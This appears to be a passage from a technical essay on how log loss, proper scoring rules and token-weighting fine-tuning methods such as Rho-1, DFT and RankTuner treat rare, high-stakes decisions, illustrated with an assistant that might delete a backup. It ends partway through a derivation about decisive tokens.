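Some people think log loss punishes errors in small probabilities too heavily. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to treat small differences between small probabilities so seriously, and to give an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for something that then happens. Among the solar flare forecasts they compare, the Korean Space Weather Agency's has an infinite log score but a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193, where lower is better). Levinstein takes a middle position. It matters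 to a homeowner buying insurance whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%, but hardly anyone would act differently on one in a million and one in ten million.

These results concern yes-or-no events, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Log loss carries over easily. For any group of tokens $G$ that contains the observed token $a$,

$$-\ln \pi(a\mid c) = -\ln \pi(G\mid c) - \ln \pi(a\mid G, c),$$

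so the loss on a token includes the ordinary yes-or-no log loss on whether the next token falls in the group. If $G$ contains the ways of starting a safe command, the model pays for misjudging the probability of a safe command with the weights above.

For imitation, the most important case is a harmful action that the demonstrator never takes. If the model gives it probability $p$, the excess log loss is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is close to $p$ when $p$ is small. If the model samples its actions, its expected harm is also proportional to $p$. The excess Brier score on the same yes-or-no question is $p^2$, so reducing $p$ further barely changes it once $p$ is small. Reducing $p$ from 1% to 0.1% lowers the log loss by about 0.009 and the Brier score by about 0.0001. Within this one context, log loss is a reasonable stand-in for harm.

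### When one model cannot serve every cost

If a model's probabilities are exactly right, they lead to the best choice at every threshold, so the weight function matters only when the model is imperfect. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot a forecast's average cost against $\theta$ and call the plot a Murphy curve. A forecast whose curve lies below another's everywhere is better for every decision maker and under every proper score. When two curves cross, the weights determine which forecast scores better.

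Buja and colleagues argue that log loss can work poorly for a simple model here. Its weights rise towards infinity at both ends of the cost scale, and a model too rigid to do well at both ends may do badly at both. They suggest concentrating the weights around the cost ratio of interest, and expect this to help simple models, such as linear ones, more than flexible ones.

Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, compared log loss with scoring rules that put more weight on high thresholds. They used software that judges whether a given person is speaking in a recording, and converted its raw scores into probabilities with a formula that had two adjustable numbers. They fitted the formula to about 120 million scores and tested it on about 80 million trials. The test measured costs only at two high thresholds, where accepting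 a match required evidence about 100 or 1,000 times as likely if the speakers were the same as if they were different. The rules with more weight on high thresholds beat log loss on this test, but one of them, the Brier score, fitted worse than log loss at lower thresholds.

The gain came from the two-number formula, which could not fit every threshold at once. A large language model is far more flexible, so its gain might be much smaller. Brümmer and Doddington also warn that the result may not hold with little training data, and that the wide spread of weights in log loss helps prevent overfitting in more complex systems.

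### The same weight for every context

Within one decision, the ratio of costs affects Alice's choice but their total $W$ does not, so $W$ dropped out. She needs $W$ to compare errors across several decisions. In Levinstein's example, the same blackjack hand matters far more at a \$1,000 table than at a \$1 table, although the odds are identical.

Levinstein therefore multiplies the chance of facing each problem by its expected stakes to get the weight $\omega(\theta)$. He then gives each proposition its own scoring rule and adds up the scores. A forecaster is much more likely to have to act on whether it will rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so errors about the rain should count for more.

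The average log loss of a language model uses the same weight function in every context and weights contexts only by how often they occur. Suppose the demonstrator would never use a certain word in a greeting and would never delete the backup. Each time either context occurs, a model that gives the wrong choice a 10% probability incurs the same excess loss.

The heavy weight on lopsided costs does not correct this, because it makes the loss sensitive to small probabilities in every context, including those where the choice doesn't matter. Much of the pressure to get small probabilities right therefore applies to rare but harmless phrasings.

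### Weights that depend only on the context

Developers can put the stakes back by multiplying the loss at each step by a weight. Suppose the weight $w(c)$ is positive and depends only on the context. With the demonstrator's frequencies $d^*(c)$, the expected loss becomes

$$L_w(\pi) = \sum_c d^*(c)\,w(c)\,H(c) + \sum_c d^*(c)\,w(c)\,\mathrm{KL}(c).$$

As in the unweighted case, only the second sum depends on the model, and it is zero only if the model matches the demonstrator in every context that occurs. If the model can represent the demonstrator's policy, that policy still minimizes the expected loss, whatever the weights. Weighting a context by 100 has the same effect on the expected loss as making it 100 times more frequent.

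Such weights change which errors remain when the match is imperfect. In the example of 10,000 commands, the harmless directory listings contributed about 1,900 times as much excess loss as the backup decision. If the backup context has a weight of 10,000, it contributes about five times as much as the listings. Training is then pushed strongly toward fixing the backup first, although the ideal probabilities stay the same. Weights cannot help with contexts that never appear in the training data.

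The proof assumes that the model can tell the contexts apart. The assistant that cannot tell a lone backup from a temporary file learned to delete 99.9% of the time, at a cost of about 9,991 units of harm per thousand decisions. Weighting the backup cases by 10,000, the harm of losing one, changes the best probability of deletion to

$$p = \frac{0.999}{0.999 + 0.001 \times 10{,}000} \approx 0.091,$$

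and the harm falls to about 1,817 units. The demonstrator's probability given what the assistant can see is still 99.9%. The developer gave weights to two contexts, but the assistant sees only one, so the weights act on the choice between deleting and keeping.

### Weights that depend on the action

Suppose now that, within one context, the weight $v(a)$ depends on which action the demonstrator took. The expected loss in that context is $-\sum_a v(a)\,\pi^*(a\mid c)\ln \pi(a\mid c)$. Let $Z = \sum_b v(b)\,\pi^*(b\mid c)$ and define

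$$\tilde\pi(a\mid c) = \frac{v(a)\,\pi^*(a\mid c)}{Z}.$$

These add up to 1, so they are probabilities, and the loss is $Z$ times the ordinary log loss against $\tilde\pi$. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by reporting $\tilde\pi$, which is proportional to weight times true probability, instead of the demonstrator's distribution.

If the demonstrator takes an action 1% of the time and that action has weight 100, while all others have weight 1, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives the action probability $1/(1+0.99)$, or about 50%. The weight raises the action's odds from 1:99 to 100:99. A developer who used this weight to make the model take more care over the rare action would instead teach it to take that action about half the time.

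A mixed weight $w(c,a)$ is the product of two factors. The first, $Z(c)$, is its average over the demonstrator's actions in the context and acts as a context weight. The second, $w(c,a)/Z(c)$, changes the target. A method of weighting tokens in a language model therefore changes only the priorities among contexts if the weight would have been the same whichever token had come next. Otherwise, it also changes what the model should learn. In the housing-law responses that Heimann and Jacob measured, a higher weight on answers changes only priorities if the context already settles that an answer comes next. It also changes the target if the model might write either an answer or a citation at that point.

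The same shift occurs in medicine when developers train on balanced samples. If 1% of patients have a disease but half of the training cases do, training on those cases has much the same effect as giving each patient with the disease a weight of 99. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, correct for this by multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of the disease's odds among patients to its odds in the training sample. Here, a score of 50% becomes odds of 1:99, or a probability of 1%. Brümmer and Doddington build the correction into the system, which outputs the strength of the evidence and combines it with the prior odds in a separate step.

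The purpose of weighting can also be to change the probabilities that minimize the loss. For the administrator who deletes one vital backup in 100, a weight of 100 on the cases where the backup was kept reduces the best probability of deletion to about one in 9,900. This requires knowing that keeping the backup was the better choice, and weights based on outcomes are meant to supply that knowledge.

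### Scoring forecasts by their use

Several recent papers argue that people who evaluate forecasts should say which decisions they mean. In the 2025 critique, Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, appeared in more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification at two of the conferences. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules. Accuracy gives all the weight to $\theta = 1/2$, as if a missed cancer were no worse than an unnecessary treatment.

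Log loss and the Brier score have the opposite fault, which Assel and colleagues raised in 2017: they include cost ratios that no doctor would consider. The critique's answer is to average only over a plausible range of thresholds. For log loss, this means replacing forecasts outside the range by its nearest end and computing the log loss as usual. One then subtracts what a perfect forecast would score after the same treatment and divides by the width of the range in log-odds. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed.)

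Flores and colleagues apply this to breast cancer prevention, where guidelines have recommended the drug tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared two existing models with two of their own, one of which they modified to focus on the 2% threshold. The modified model had the worst ordinary log loss, 0.193 against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others, but the best log loss on the range from 1.66% to 3%, 0.0123 against 0.0153. The ranking held when they moved the ends of the range moderately.

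In a clinical paper, Flores, Smith and colleagues extend the approach to uncertainty about how common a disease will be where doctors use the model. They average a log score over a bounded range of prevalences. They argue that a model's probabilities need to be accurate only within the range of thresholds that doctors might face, and that calibration, meaning that events happen as often as predicted, can be worthless on its own. For example, a forecast that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot help a doctor choose between patients.

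Bounded scores suit forecasts that someone else will act on better than they suit imitation. A score covering only thresholds from 1.66% to 3% treats forecasts of 5% and 90% the same, because both are above every threshold. A doctor would treat the patient at either forecast, but a model that samples its actions would act 18 times as often at 90% as at 5%. Bounded scores also count each case once, so they change the cost ratios within a decision but give no extra weight to a case where the stakes are a thousand times higher.

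*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows how using a single threshold can hide large errors. Suppose two sources give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 for the same claim. Averaging gives 0.55, which is right if only one source applies and each is equally likely to be that source. Multiplying the odds gives 0.63, which is right if the sources have independent evidence and started from even odds. Both results lead to the same choice at a threshold of 1/2, so they can't be distinguished by accuracy. They lead to different choices at a threshold of 0.6, which applies when a false alarm costs one and a half times as much as a miss.

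*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) addresses a different problem, that a wrong forecast over several classes can score better than a right one. When the second class is the true one, the forecast (0.51, 0.49, 0) is wrong, yet its Brier score of 0.520 is better than the 0.653 of another forecast that favours the right class. The log score has the same problem. Ahmadian calculates the smallest penalty for wrong answers that prevents such reversals, and shows that the penalised score is still proper if one fixed rule settles ties. In four experiments with ten classes, larger penalties tended to select more accurate models, but the gains were not distinguishable from noise, and a fifth experiment with 47 classes did not show the pattern. The penalty is the same for every wrong answer, so it favours accuracy but does not account for the consequences of different errors.

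### Training on the cost of the decision

In the common predict-then-optimise approach to planning, a model learns to forecast by minimising log loss or squared error, and a separate step picks the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model on the cost of the resulting action, so that it uses its limited capacity for distinctions that change which action the system picks.

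Log loss taught the assistant that cannot recognise the backup a 0.1% chance that the demonstrator would keep the file, which is also the chance that the file is the backup. A separate step could compare the expected harm of deleting, $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$ units, with the 0.999 units expected from keeping, and would therefore keep every file, for a total harm of 999 units per thousand decisions. Training on cost would lead to the same policy. The forecast was correct given what the assistant could see, and the harm came from sampling actions in proportion to it. Decision-focused learning can do better than predicting first and then choosing only when the forecast is wrong, for instance because the model is too simple.

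Decision costs are also hard to train on. When a system acts if its forecast exceeds a threshold, a small change in the forecast usually leaves the cost unchanged, but the cost jumps when the forecast crosses the threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improving the forecast. Buja and colleagues call such losses unsuitable for estimation and recommend smooth proper scoring rules instead. Developers can also smooth the decision, but then they train on an approximation of its cost.

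A policy that samples its actions does not have this problem. If it acts with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p\,\theta(1-\eta) + (1-p)(1-\theta)\eta$, which changes smoothly with $p$ at a constant slope of $\theta-\eta$. But a linear cost is lowest at an endpoint, so the best policy always acts or never acts. With equal costs, this expression is proportional to the expected absolute difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome, and Buja and colleagues give absolute difference as an example of a loss that is not proper. Where the demonstrator varies between two options, a model trained this way would put all its probability on the one that costs slightly less instead of imitating the variation.

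The main weakness of decision-focused learning is that someone must supply the costs in advance, and the trained model suits only those costs. Suppose the backup turns out to be worth 500 units instead of 10,000. Deleting every file would now do 500 units of harm per thousand decisions, but the policy trained on the old cost still keeps every file and does 999. The log-loss forecast of 0.1% remains correct, and recalculating the expected harm per decision, 0.5 units for deleting and 0.999 for keeping, switches the choice to deleting. A record of a demonstrator's actions contains no costs, so decision-focused learning needs information that imitation was meant to make unnecessary.

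Ahmadian describes an intermediate approach by Shahroudi and colleagues (2025) for forecasts of continuous quantities. A neural network learns the weights of a proper scoring rule, so that the score agrees with the value of the decisions people make from the forecast.

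## How loss is spread over tokens, and training on selected tokens

Developers who have no data on how bad each mistake would be can still compute other things from a demonstrator's text, such as how badly a model predicts each token or how many documents contain a given word. Since 2024, several groups have used these quantities to train on some tokens more than others, or to skip some tokens. Most of them wanted better benchmark scores in mathematics and coding, so readers have to work out from the formulas how the methods would affect a rare, high-stakes decision.

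### Whose loss changes during training

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, trained TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a further 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. They saved a copy of the model after every billion tokens and computed each copy's loss on the same validation text of about 320,000 tokens. For each validation token, they fitted a straight line to its losses across the copies, then sorted the tokens into four groups by comparing the line's values at its start and end.

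| Group | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed low | Loss changed by at most 0.2 and ended at or below the average | 51% |
| Fell | Loss fell by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Rose | Loss rose by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Stayed high | Loss changed by at most 0.2 and ended above the average | 11% |

The loss rose on about one token in eight while the average loss fell. Lin and colleagues call the groups that changed "high to low" and "low to high", but they sort tokens into them only by the change in loss. A token whose loss fell from 6 to 5.5 counts as "high to low", although the model still predicts it very badly. They think the tokens whose loss stayed high are mostly unpredictable, which would make their loss mainly entropy. Many of the tokens with unstable losses came from garbled text, timetables and bibliographies, though some were ordinary conjunctions, word endings and punctuation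 marks.

These are shares of tokens. Lin and colleagues do not report each group's share of the total loss, but their grouping rules put limits on it. Every token in the group that stayed high ended with an above-average loss, so that group accounted for more than 11% of the final total, and the group that stayed low accounted for at most 51%. The real shares could be far from these limits. For example, if tokens that stayed high averaged 5 nats, tokens that stayed low 0.2 and the rest 2, the 11% of tokens that stayed high would account for 39% of the loss and the 51% that stayed low for 7%. If the tokens that stayed high are as unpredictable as Lin and colleagues suspect, much of that 39% would remain however much the model was trained.

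A decisive token can easily fall into the group whose loss stayed low, which Lin and colleagues regard as already learned. For example, an assistant that keeps the only backup with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 on that step. Raising the probability to 0.99 makes losing the backup ten times rarer but lowers the loss by only 0.095, so the token would stay in the low-loss group.

### How Rho-1 chooses its tokens

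Lin and colleagues concluded that training on every token wastes effort, and developed selective language modelling, naming the resulting models Rho-1. They first train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen dataset. For mathematics, this was half a billion tokens of curated and GPT-generated material, and the reference model started from the same base model as the one they wanted to improve. They then score each token in the large web corpus by subtracting the reference model's loss from the loss of the model in training. Finally, they average the log loss over only the highest-scoring tokens in each batch, 60% for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for the larger Mistral-7B. The model still reads the other tokens as context.

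Lin and colleagues call the score "excess loss", although it differs from the KL term that usually goes by that name. For a token $a$ in context $c$ it equals

$$-\ln \pi(a\mid c) + \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c) = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)}{\pi(a\mid c)}.$$

This score, averaged over the tokens the demonstrator might have written, is $\mathrm{KL}(c) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{ref}}(c)$, the model's excess loss minus the reference model's. The entropy cancels, so a position that is equally unpredictable for both models scores about zero. Selecting tokens by raw loss would instead fill the training set with gibberish.

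On a single token, however, the score depends on which token occurred, so the selection works like an action-dependent weight and pulls the model towards the reference model. Lin and colleagues intend this, because the reference data represent the kind of text they want.

Whether the token for a rare decision is selected for training therefore depends on the reference data. If the reference model keeps the backup with probability 0.999 and the model in training with 0.9, the score is 0.104, and the token is selected if that score is in the top 60% of the batch. If the reference data contained no system administration and the reference model gives only 0.5, the score is −0.59. The token would then probably not be selected, even though the model in training still makes the wrong choice one time in ten. Neither score depends on how valuable the backup is.

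### Where Rho-1's gains came from

On nine mathematics benchmarks, with worked examples in the prompt, the 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 21.6% after ordinary training on the web pages and 38.1% after selective training, a gain of 16.5 points. For Mistral-7B, the averages were 55.8% and 66.2%, a gain of 10.4 points. The gaps narrowed to 6.2 and 2.7 points after Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on 69,000 solutions that use external tools. In a run on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, selective training raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points.

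An ablation helps show how much of this gain came from skipping bad tokens and how much from the curated reference data. Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on the web pages alone and used it to drop tokens to which it gave a high loss or a high entropy. The best version raised the average over six benchmarks from 21.5% to 24.8%, whereas selection with the curated reference model had raised the same average by about 22.6 points. The two runs also used different scoring rules, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that filtering out noise accounts for a small part of the gain.

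Selective training also significantly raised the loss on the unselected tokens. Lin and colleagues saw no harm from this, and across five checkpoints accuracy on two benchmarks improved as the loss on selected tokens fell. But an average over benchmark questions would hardly reflect errors on one rare decision among the 30% to 40% of tokens that training skipped. Lin and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on fewer than 100 billion tokens, and they acknowledge that much larger models may learn to focus on useful material without help.

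### Weights based on the probability of the recorded token

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply the same idea to fine-tuning. Li and colleagues write them all in one form, which multiplies a recorded token's loss, $-\ln p$, by a nonnegative weight and treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient.

Token Cleaning sets the weights before training. It estimates how much each token would influence training and gives it a weight of one or zero, so a removed token stays out throughout training. The other methods recompute their weights as the model changes. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) uses the model's probability $p$ for each token as the weight. ProFit gives a weight of one to tokens whose probability is above a threshold and zero to the rest. TALR raises $p$ to a power that depends on the losses in the batch, and sets a minimum weight.

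DFT's formula looks like a small change to log loss, but it leads to a different objective. The gradient of its loss on one token is

$$p\,\nabla(-\ln p) = -p\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p} = -\nabla p,$$

so a DFT step raises the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Averaged over the demonstrator's choices in a context, the steps maximise

$$\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid c)\,\pi(a\mid c),$$

which is the chance that an action sampled from the model matches one sampled from the demonstrator. In effect, DFT is reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a match. The sum is linear in the model's probabilities, so its maximum puts all the probability on the demonstrator's most common action. The update to each logit is $\pi(a\mid c)\big(\pi^*(a\mid c) - m\big)$, where $m$ is the current value of the sum. With two options, the more common one gains at every step, however small its lead.

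Whether this is good depends on what the common action is. If a demonstrator deletes one vital backup in 100, DFT would produce a model that never deletes one, which is safer than a faithful copy. But log loss trained the assistant that can't tell a lone backup from a temporary file to delete in 99.9% of cases, and DFT would train it to always delete. If an operator stops a machine one time in 50 on screens that look the same to the model, DFT trains the model never to stop it.

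TALR's weight, $p^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ below one, gives a result in between. The updates maximise $\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid c)\,\pi(a\mid c)^\alpha$, so the best probabilities are proportional to $\pi^*(a\mid c)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ they are proportional to the square of the demonstrator's probabilities, and an action the demonstrator takes 1% of the time falls to about 0.01%. TALR's floor on the weight limits this effect, because where the floor applies, the weight is constant and the update is that of ordinary log loss.

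ProFit's result depends on where the model starts. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the demonstrator takes an action 30% of the time. A model that starts at 20% keeps learning from the examples and can settle at 30%. A model that starts at 5% is never trained on examples of that action, but it is still trained on the others, which push the action's probability towards zero.

### Weights that allow for uncertainty

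Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) weights each token by the entropy of the model's prediction, computed over its 20 most likely tokens and scaled to lie between zero and one. The weight depends only on the context, not on which token the demonstrator wrote, so matching the demonstrator's probabilities still minimizes the weighted loss. But the weight is near zero wherever the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong. The low weight is meant to stop fine-tuning from overwriting what the model already knows.

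Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, argue that neither probability nor entropy is enough by itself. A filler word such as "umm" appears where entropy is high, so entropy weighting emphasises it, while a word with good synonyms has a low probability without being a mistake. Their method, RankTuner, looks at how far down the model's list of candidates the recorded token stood, and compares that rank with the rank one would expect if the model had drawn the token itself. In practice they approximate the comparison with the weight

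$$S = \big(p\,s(H)\big)^{-K}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{\big(\log_2(\xi+1)\big)^2},$$

where $s(H)$ is a lower bound on the expected rank computed from the entropy, and $\xi$ is the larger of the token's actual rank and $s(H)$. The weight is large when the model was sure of itself and the recorded token was not what it predicted. For mathematics Yu and colleagues multiply $S$ by $p$, as in DFT, and for general fine-tuning they use $S$ alone.

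The backup decision shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the demonstrator always keeps the backup, but the model, which has only two options, gives keeping it a probability of 1%. Suppose also that on a routine step with two options, the model gives the recorded one 90%. The table compares the upward push on the logit of the recorded action in each case, which is the weight times $1-p$. ProFit's threshold is set at 10% for illustration.

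| Method | Push on the safe action (1%) | Push on the routine action (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| DFT | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| ProFit | 0 | 0.10 |
| EAFT | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| RankTuner, mathematics version | 0.062 | 0.091 |
| RankTuner, general version | 6.2 | 0.10 |

A higher learning rate would scale up a whole row, so the useful comparison is between the two columns. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a correction about ten times as large on the dangerous step as on the routine one, while DFT's correction is about nine times as large on the routine step. If each update were small and changed the two logits directly, raising the safe action from 1% to 50% would take about 19 times as many examples with DFT as with ordinary fine-tuning. With ProFit, the model would learn nothing from these examples, though training on similar contexts might still help.

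RankTuner's general version would correct the dangerous step far more strongly than log loss does. It would do the same for a typing error in the record, because both tokens are surprising. Yu and colleagues tested this by inserting noise into training text and measuring how much of it fell in the 10% of tokens that each method ranked highest. RankTuner avoided noise best, with 26% of the inserted tokens in its top 10%, compared with 40% for probability weighting and 55% for entropy weighting.

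### Results on mathematics and code

Li and colleagues compared most of these methods on three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. When the models were fine-tuned on worked solutions, DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15 to 17 points on average over five mathematics benchmarks. ProFit and TALR also made large gains, while EAFT stayed within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning. For code, DFT scored 2.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest model, but 1.0 point lower on the largest and 5.7 points lower on the third.

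The derivation implies that DFT should make a model's answers less varied, and Yu and colleagues found signs of this. They sampled 16 answers to each problem and reported the chance that a single answer was right and the chance that at least one of the 16 was. Across two models and five benchmarks, DFT beat ordinary fine-tuning on the single-answer measure in all ten comparisons, but did worse on the 16-answer measure in six and tied in one. It also reduced the entropy of the model's predictions more sharply than any other method they tested.

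This trade-off can be worthwhile in mathematics. On one benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the single-answer accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 65% to 55%, whereas DFT raised it to 71%. A solution may take hundreds of steps, so a model that samples its tokens has many chances to pick an unlikely one and go wrong. Sharper probabilities remove some of those chances. Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens the probabilities, but the main comparison used a temperature of 1 throughout, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a lower temperature would have brought without DFT.

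DFT's advantage was less reliable outside mathematics. On school science questions, the DFT model scored 26.5% and the ordinary fine-tuned model scored 42.3%. On harder science questions, DFT was slightly ahead, at 27.9% to 25.0%. RankTuner scored 53.6% and 29.6% on the two sets. All of these tests count each question equally, so a method could improve the average while making a rare, serious mistake more common.

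### Weights based on word counts

Some developers take the weights from the text instead of from the model. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, borrow a formula from search engines, which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by a measure of how few documents contain it. They apply it to tokens, with training sequences as the documents. For a token that occurs $\mathrm{tf}$ times in its sequence and appears in $\mathrm{df}$ of the last $N$ sequences, the weight before rescaling is

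$$\mathrm{tf}\times\left(\ln\frac{1+N}{1+\mathrm{df}} + 1\right).$$

They count over the last 16 batches and rescale the weights so that they average one.

The weighting is meant to emphasise distinctive words such as "relativity" and play down words such as "the". With 128 sequences in the count, a token that appears in all of them gets a factor of 1 and a token that appears in only one gets a factor of 5.2. But the factor is then multiplied by the number of times the token occurs in the sequence. If "the" occurs ten times in a sequence, each occurrence has a raw weight of 10, while a command that occurs once, and in no other sequence, has a raw weight of 5.2, about half as much.

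Rarity is also a poor guide to stakes. Leaving out a common word like "not" can reverse an instruction, while an error in an unusual surname in a list may have no consequences. Because the weight depends on which word came next, the weighting also teaches the model to use highly weighted words more often than the writer did.

Li, Larson and Leach used the method to reduce word-for-word memorisation, with some success. They mixed 100 target passages, each repeated ten times, into a set of 20,000 training sequences, then gave the trained models the start of each passage to continue. Under light fine-tuning, the longest stretch that a model copied exactly was 14% shorter on average across five models. When they updated all of TinyLlama's parameters, it was 58% shorter, falling from 8.3 tokens to 3.5. They report that perplexity, a measure derived from log loss, and scores on summarising and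 answering questions held up. These results don't show whether the models made better choices.

### Choosing tokens with a teacher's help

The fine-tuning methods above all rely on one recorded token to judge whether the model or the record is wrong. On-policy distillation makes this easier to judge because the expert (the teacher) gives a probability for every possible next token in the text the learner (the student) writes. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, use these probabilities to choose which tokens to train on. At each position, they measure the student's entropy and the KL divergence from the student's prediction to the teacher's, then group the positions by whether each measure is high or low.

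Positions where the student was confident and agreed with the teacher made up 40% to 47% of the total. Another 40% to 52% were positions where the student was uncertain. In the remaining 3% to 15% the student was confident and the teacher disagreed. Any rule that gives more weight to higher entropy and none at zero entropy will nearly ignore this last group, since it treats a confident mistake exactly like a confident correct answer. Xu and colleagues therefore scale both measures to lie between zero and one, and score each position by

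$$s = \hat h + \hat\delta - \hat h\,\hat\delta,$$

where $\hat h$ is the entropy and $\hat\delta$ the divergence. The score is high if either measure is high.

Training on the top half of positions by this score raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter student on 500 mathematics problems from 76.7% to 79.1%. Training on the bottom half gave 72.3%. Xu and colleagues reached 76.1% with fewer than 10% of the tokens by training only on confident mistakes. Ranking positions by divergence while ignoring entropy gave lower accuracy for the same number of tokens.

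The result closest to a high-stakes decision comes from a planning benchmark, in which a model must arrange a trip that meets a traveller's requirements. Training on the 20% of tokens with the most confident mistakes raised the share of requirements the student met from 11.7% to 12.6% with one teacher, and from 12.8% to 13.6% with another. The student still missed nearly nine requirements in ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training helped because one confident mistake, such as booking a closed venue, can ruin a whole plan. This is plausible, but they did not trace failed plans back to particular tokens.

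Distillation of this kind also penalizes dangerous actions that the student takes and the teacher avoids more heavily than log loss does, because its divergence averages over the student's choices instead of the demonstrator's. For example, if the student deletes the backup with probability 0.1 and the teacher with probability 0.001, the excess log loss on the teacher's choices is 0.10 nats, while the student-to-teacher divergence is 0.37 nats.

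The selection still doesn't account for the consequences of an error. Xu and colleagues define the ideal token weights as those that most reduce the average distillation loss after one training step. A token where the student confidently writes "determine" and the teacher strongly prefers "calculate" can score as high as one where the student confidently deletes a backup. The method finds places where the student differs from a better teacher, so it helps with a rare decision if the teacher favors the right choice and the decision comes up in text the student generates.

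### What non-negative weights cannot undo

Li and colleagues point out that when the recorded action is wrong, a non-negative weight cannot correct it directly. A positive weight only changes the size of the update, so the recorded token's logit still goes up and all the others still go down. A weight of zero cancels the update. Training on a record in which the administrator deletes the backup can therefore push the model toward deletion strongly, weakly or not at all, but it can't teach the model to keep the backup.

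Li and colleagues limit the claim to the direct effect of one token's loss. Training on other tokens changes the same parameters and may lower the probability of deletion indirectly. The limit is also less severe when records of the same context show different actions. If action $a$ has weight $v(a)$ and the average weight is $Z$, then averaged over the demonstrator's choices in a context, the logit of $a$ changes in proportion to $v(a)\,\pi^*(a\mid c) - Z\,\pi(a\mid c)$. This is negative whenever the model takes the action more often than it occurs in the reweighted data. Extra weight on the cases where an administrator kept the backup can therefore make the model delete less often than the administrator did. Weights fail completely only when every record in the context shows the same mistake. One solution is to subtract the loss on harmful tokens, as a method called Forgetting does, but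 developers must then judge which tokens are harmful.

Li and colleagues propose SCALE, a method that adjusts the result of fine-tuning. It first fine-tunes a model in the usual way and freezes the resulting change to the model. It then learns multipliers for that change, which vary from token to token and between parts of the network. A multiplier between zero and one weakens the change, a negative multiplier reverses it, and a multiplier greater than one amplifies it. SCALE learns the multipliers by making the model's predictions less uncertain, without using any correct answers.

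On the smallest of the three models, SCALE averaged 37.8% in mathematics, against 32.8% for DFT. Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the multipliers and reported the best one on the same benchmarks, so some of the lead may come from that choice. Reversal did seem to matter, because accuracy on this model fell by 17 points when they replaced the negative multipliers with zero. The evidence on code was mixed, and removing the reversals improved the score for one set of multipliers.

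Making a model more certain is a risky way to fix a rare decision. Li and colleagues analyse a simple case with a right and a wrong option. Reducing the model's uncertainty strengthens helpful changes if the model already favours the right option, but harmful ones if it favours the wrong option. An assistant that was already more likely than not to delete the backup would become even more likely to delete it.

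## Which tokens decide the outcome, and whether they are the hard ones

Rho-1, DFT and related methods select tokens by loss, entropy or word counts, not by whether a token changes the result. In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, researchers can measure a token's effect on the result directly. They cut a response off just before the token, have the model finish it many times, and record the share of correct answers. Then they do the same with the token included. The two shares estimate the probability of success before and after the token, and the token is decisive if that probability changes sharply.

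*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, has to add up the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. After the two 2s, the model writes a 7 instead of the 3. Its probability of answering correctly drops sharply at that token, and it goes on to answer 22 instead of 25.

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model writes the rest of the answer, the success probability is $V^\pi(c)$ before the token and $Q^\pi(c,a)$ after it. The change in success probability is therefore the token's advantage, which the performance difference lemma sums.

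### Cost and sampling noise

To analyse every token in a response of $T$ tokens with $N$ continuations from each position, the model must generate roughly $NT^2/2$ tokens, because the average continuation is half as long as the response. For a response of 1,000 tokens and 64 continuations, that is 32 million tokens. Ko and colleagues' analysis of 1,610 responses took 4,047 hours of computing on A100 GPUs, or about two and a half hours per response, and seven and a half hours per response for the hardest problems.

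The estimates are also noisy. With 64 continuations, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of nearly 9, so a 10-point drop at one token could easily be chance. Since researchers test every token in every response, they will also see some much larger drops by chance.

### Why a decisive token always has some loss

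The success probability before a token is an average over everything the model might write next, which limits how much a likely token can change it. Suppose the model gives token $a$ a probability of $q$, and let $Q_{\text{rest}}$ be the average success probability after the other tokens it might have written. Then $V = q\,Q(a) + (1-q)\,Q_{\text{rest}}$, and so

$$|V - Q(a)| = (1-q)\,|Q_{\text{rest}} - Q(a)| \;\le\; 1-q.$$

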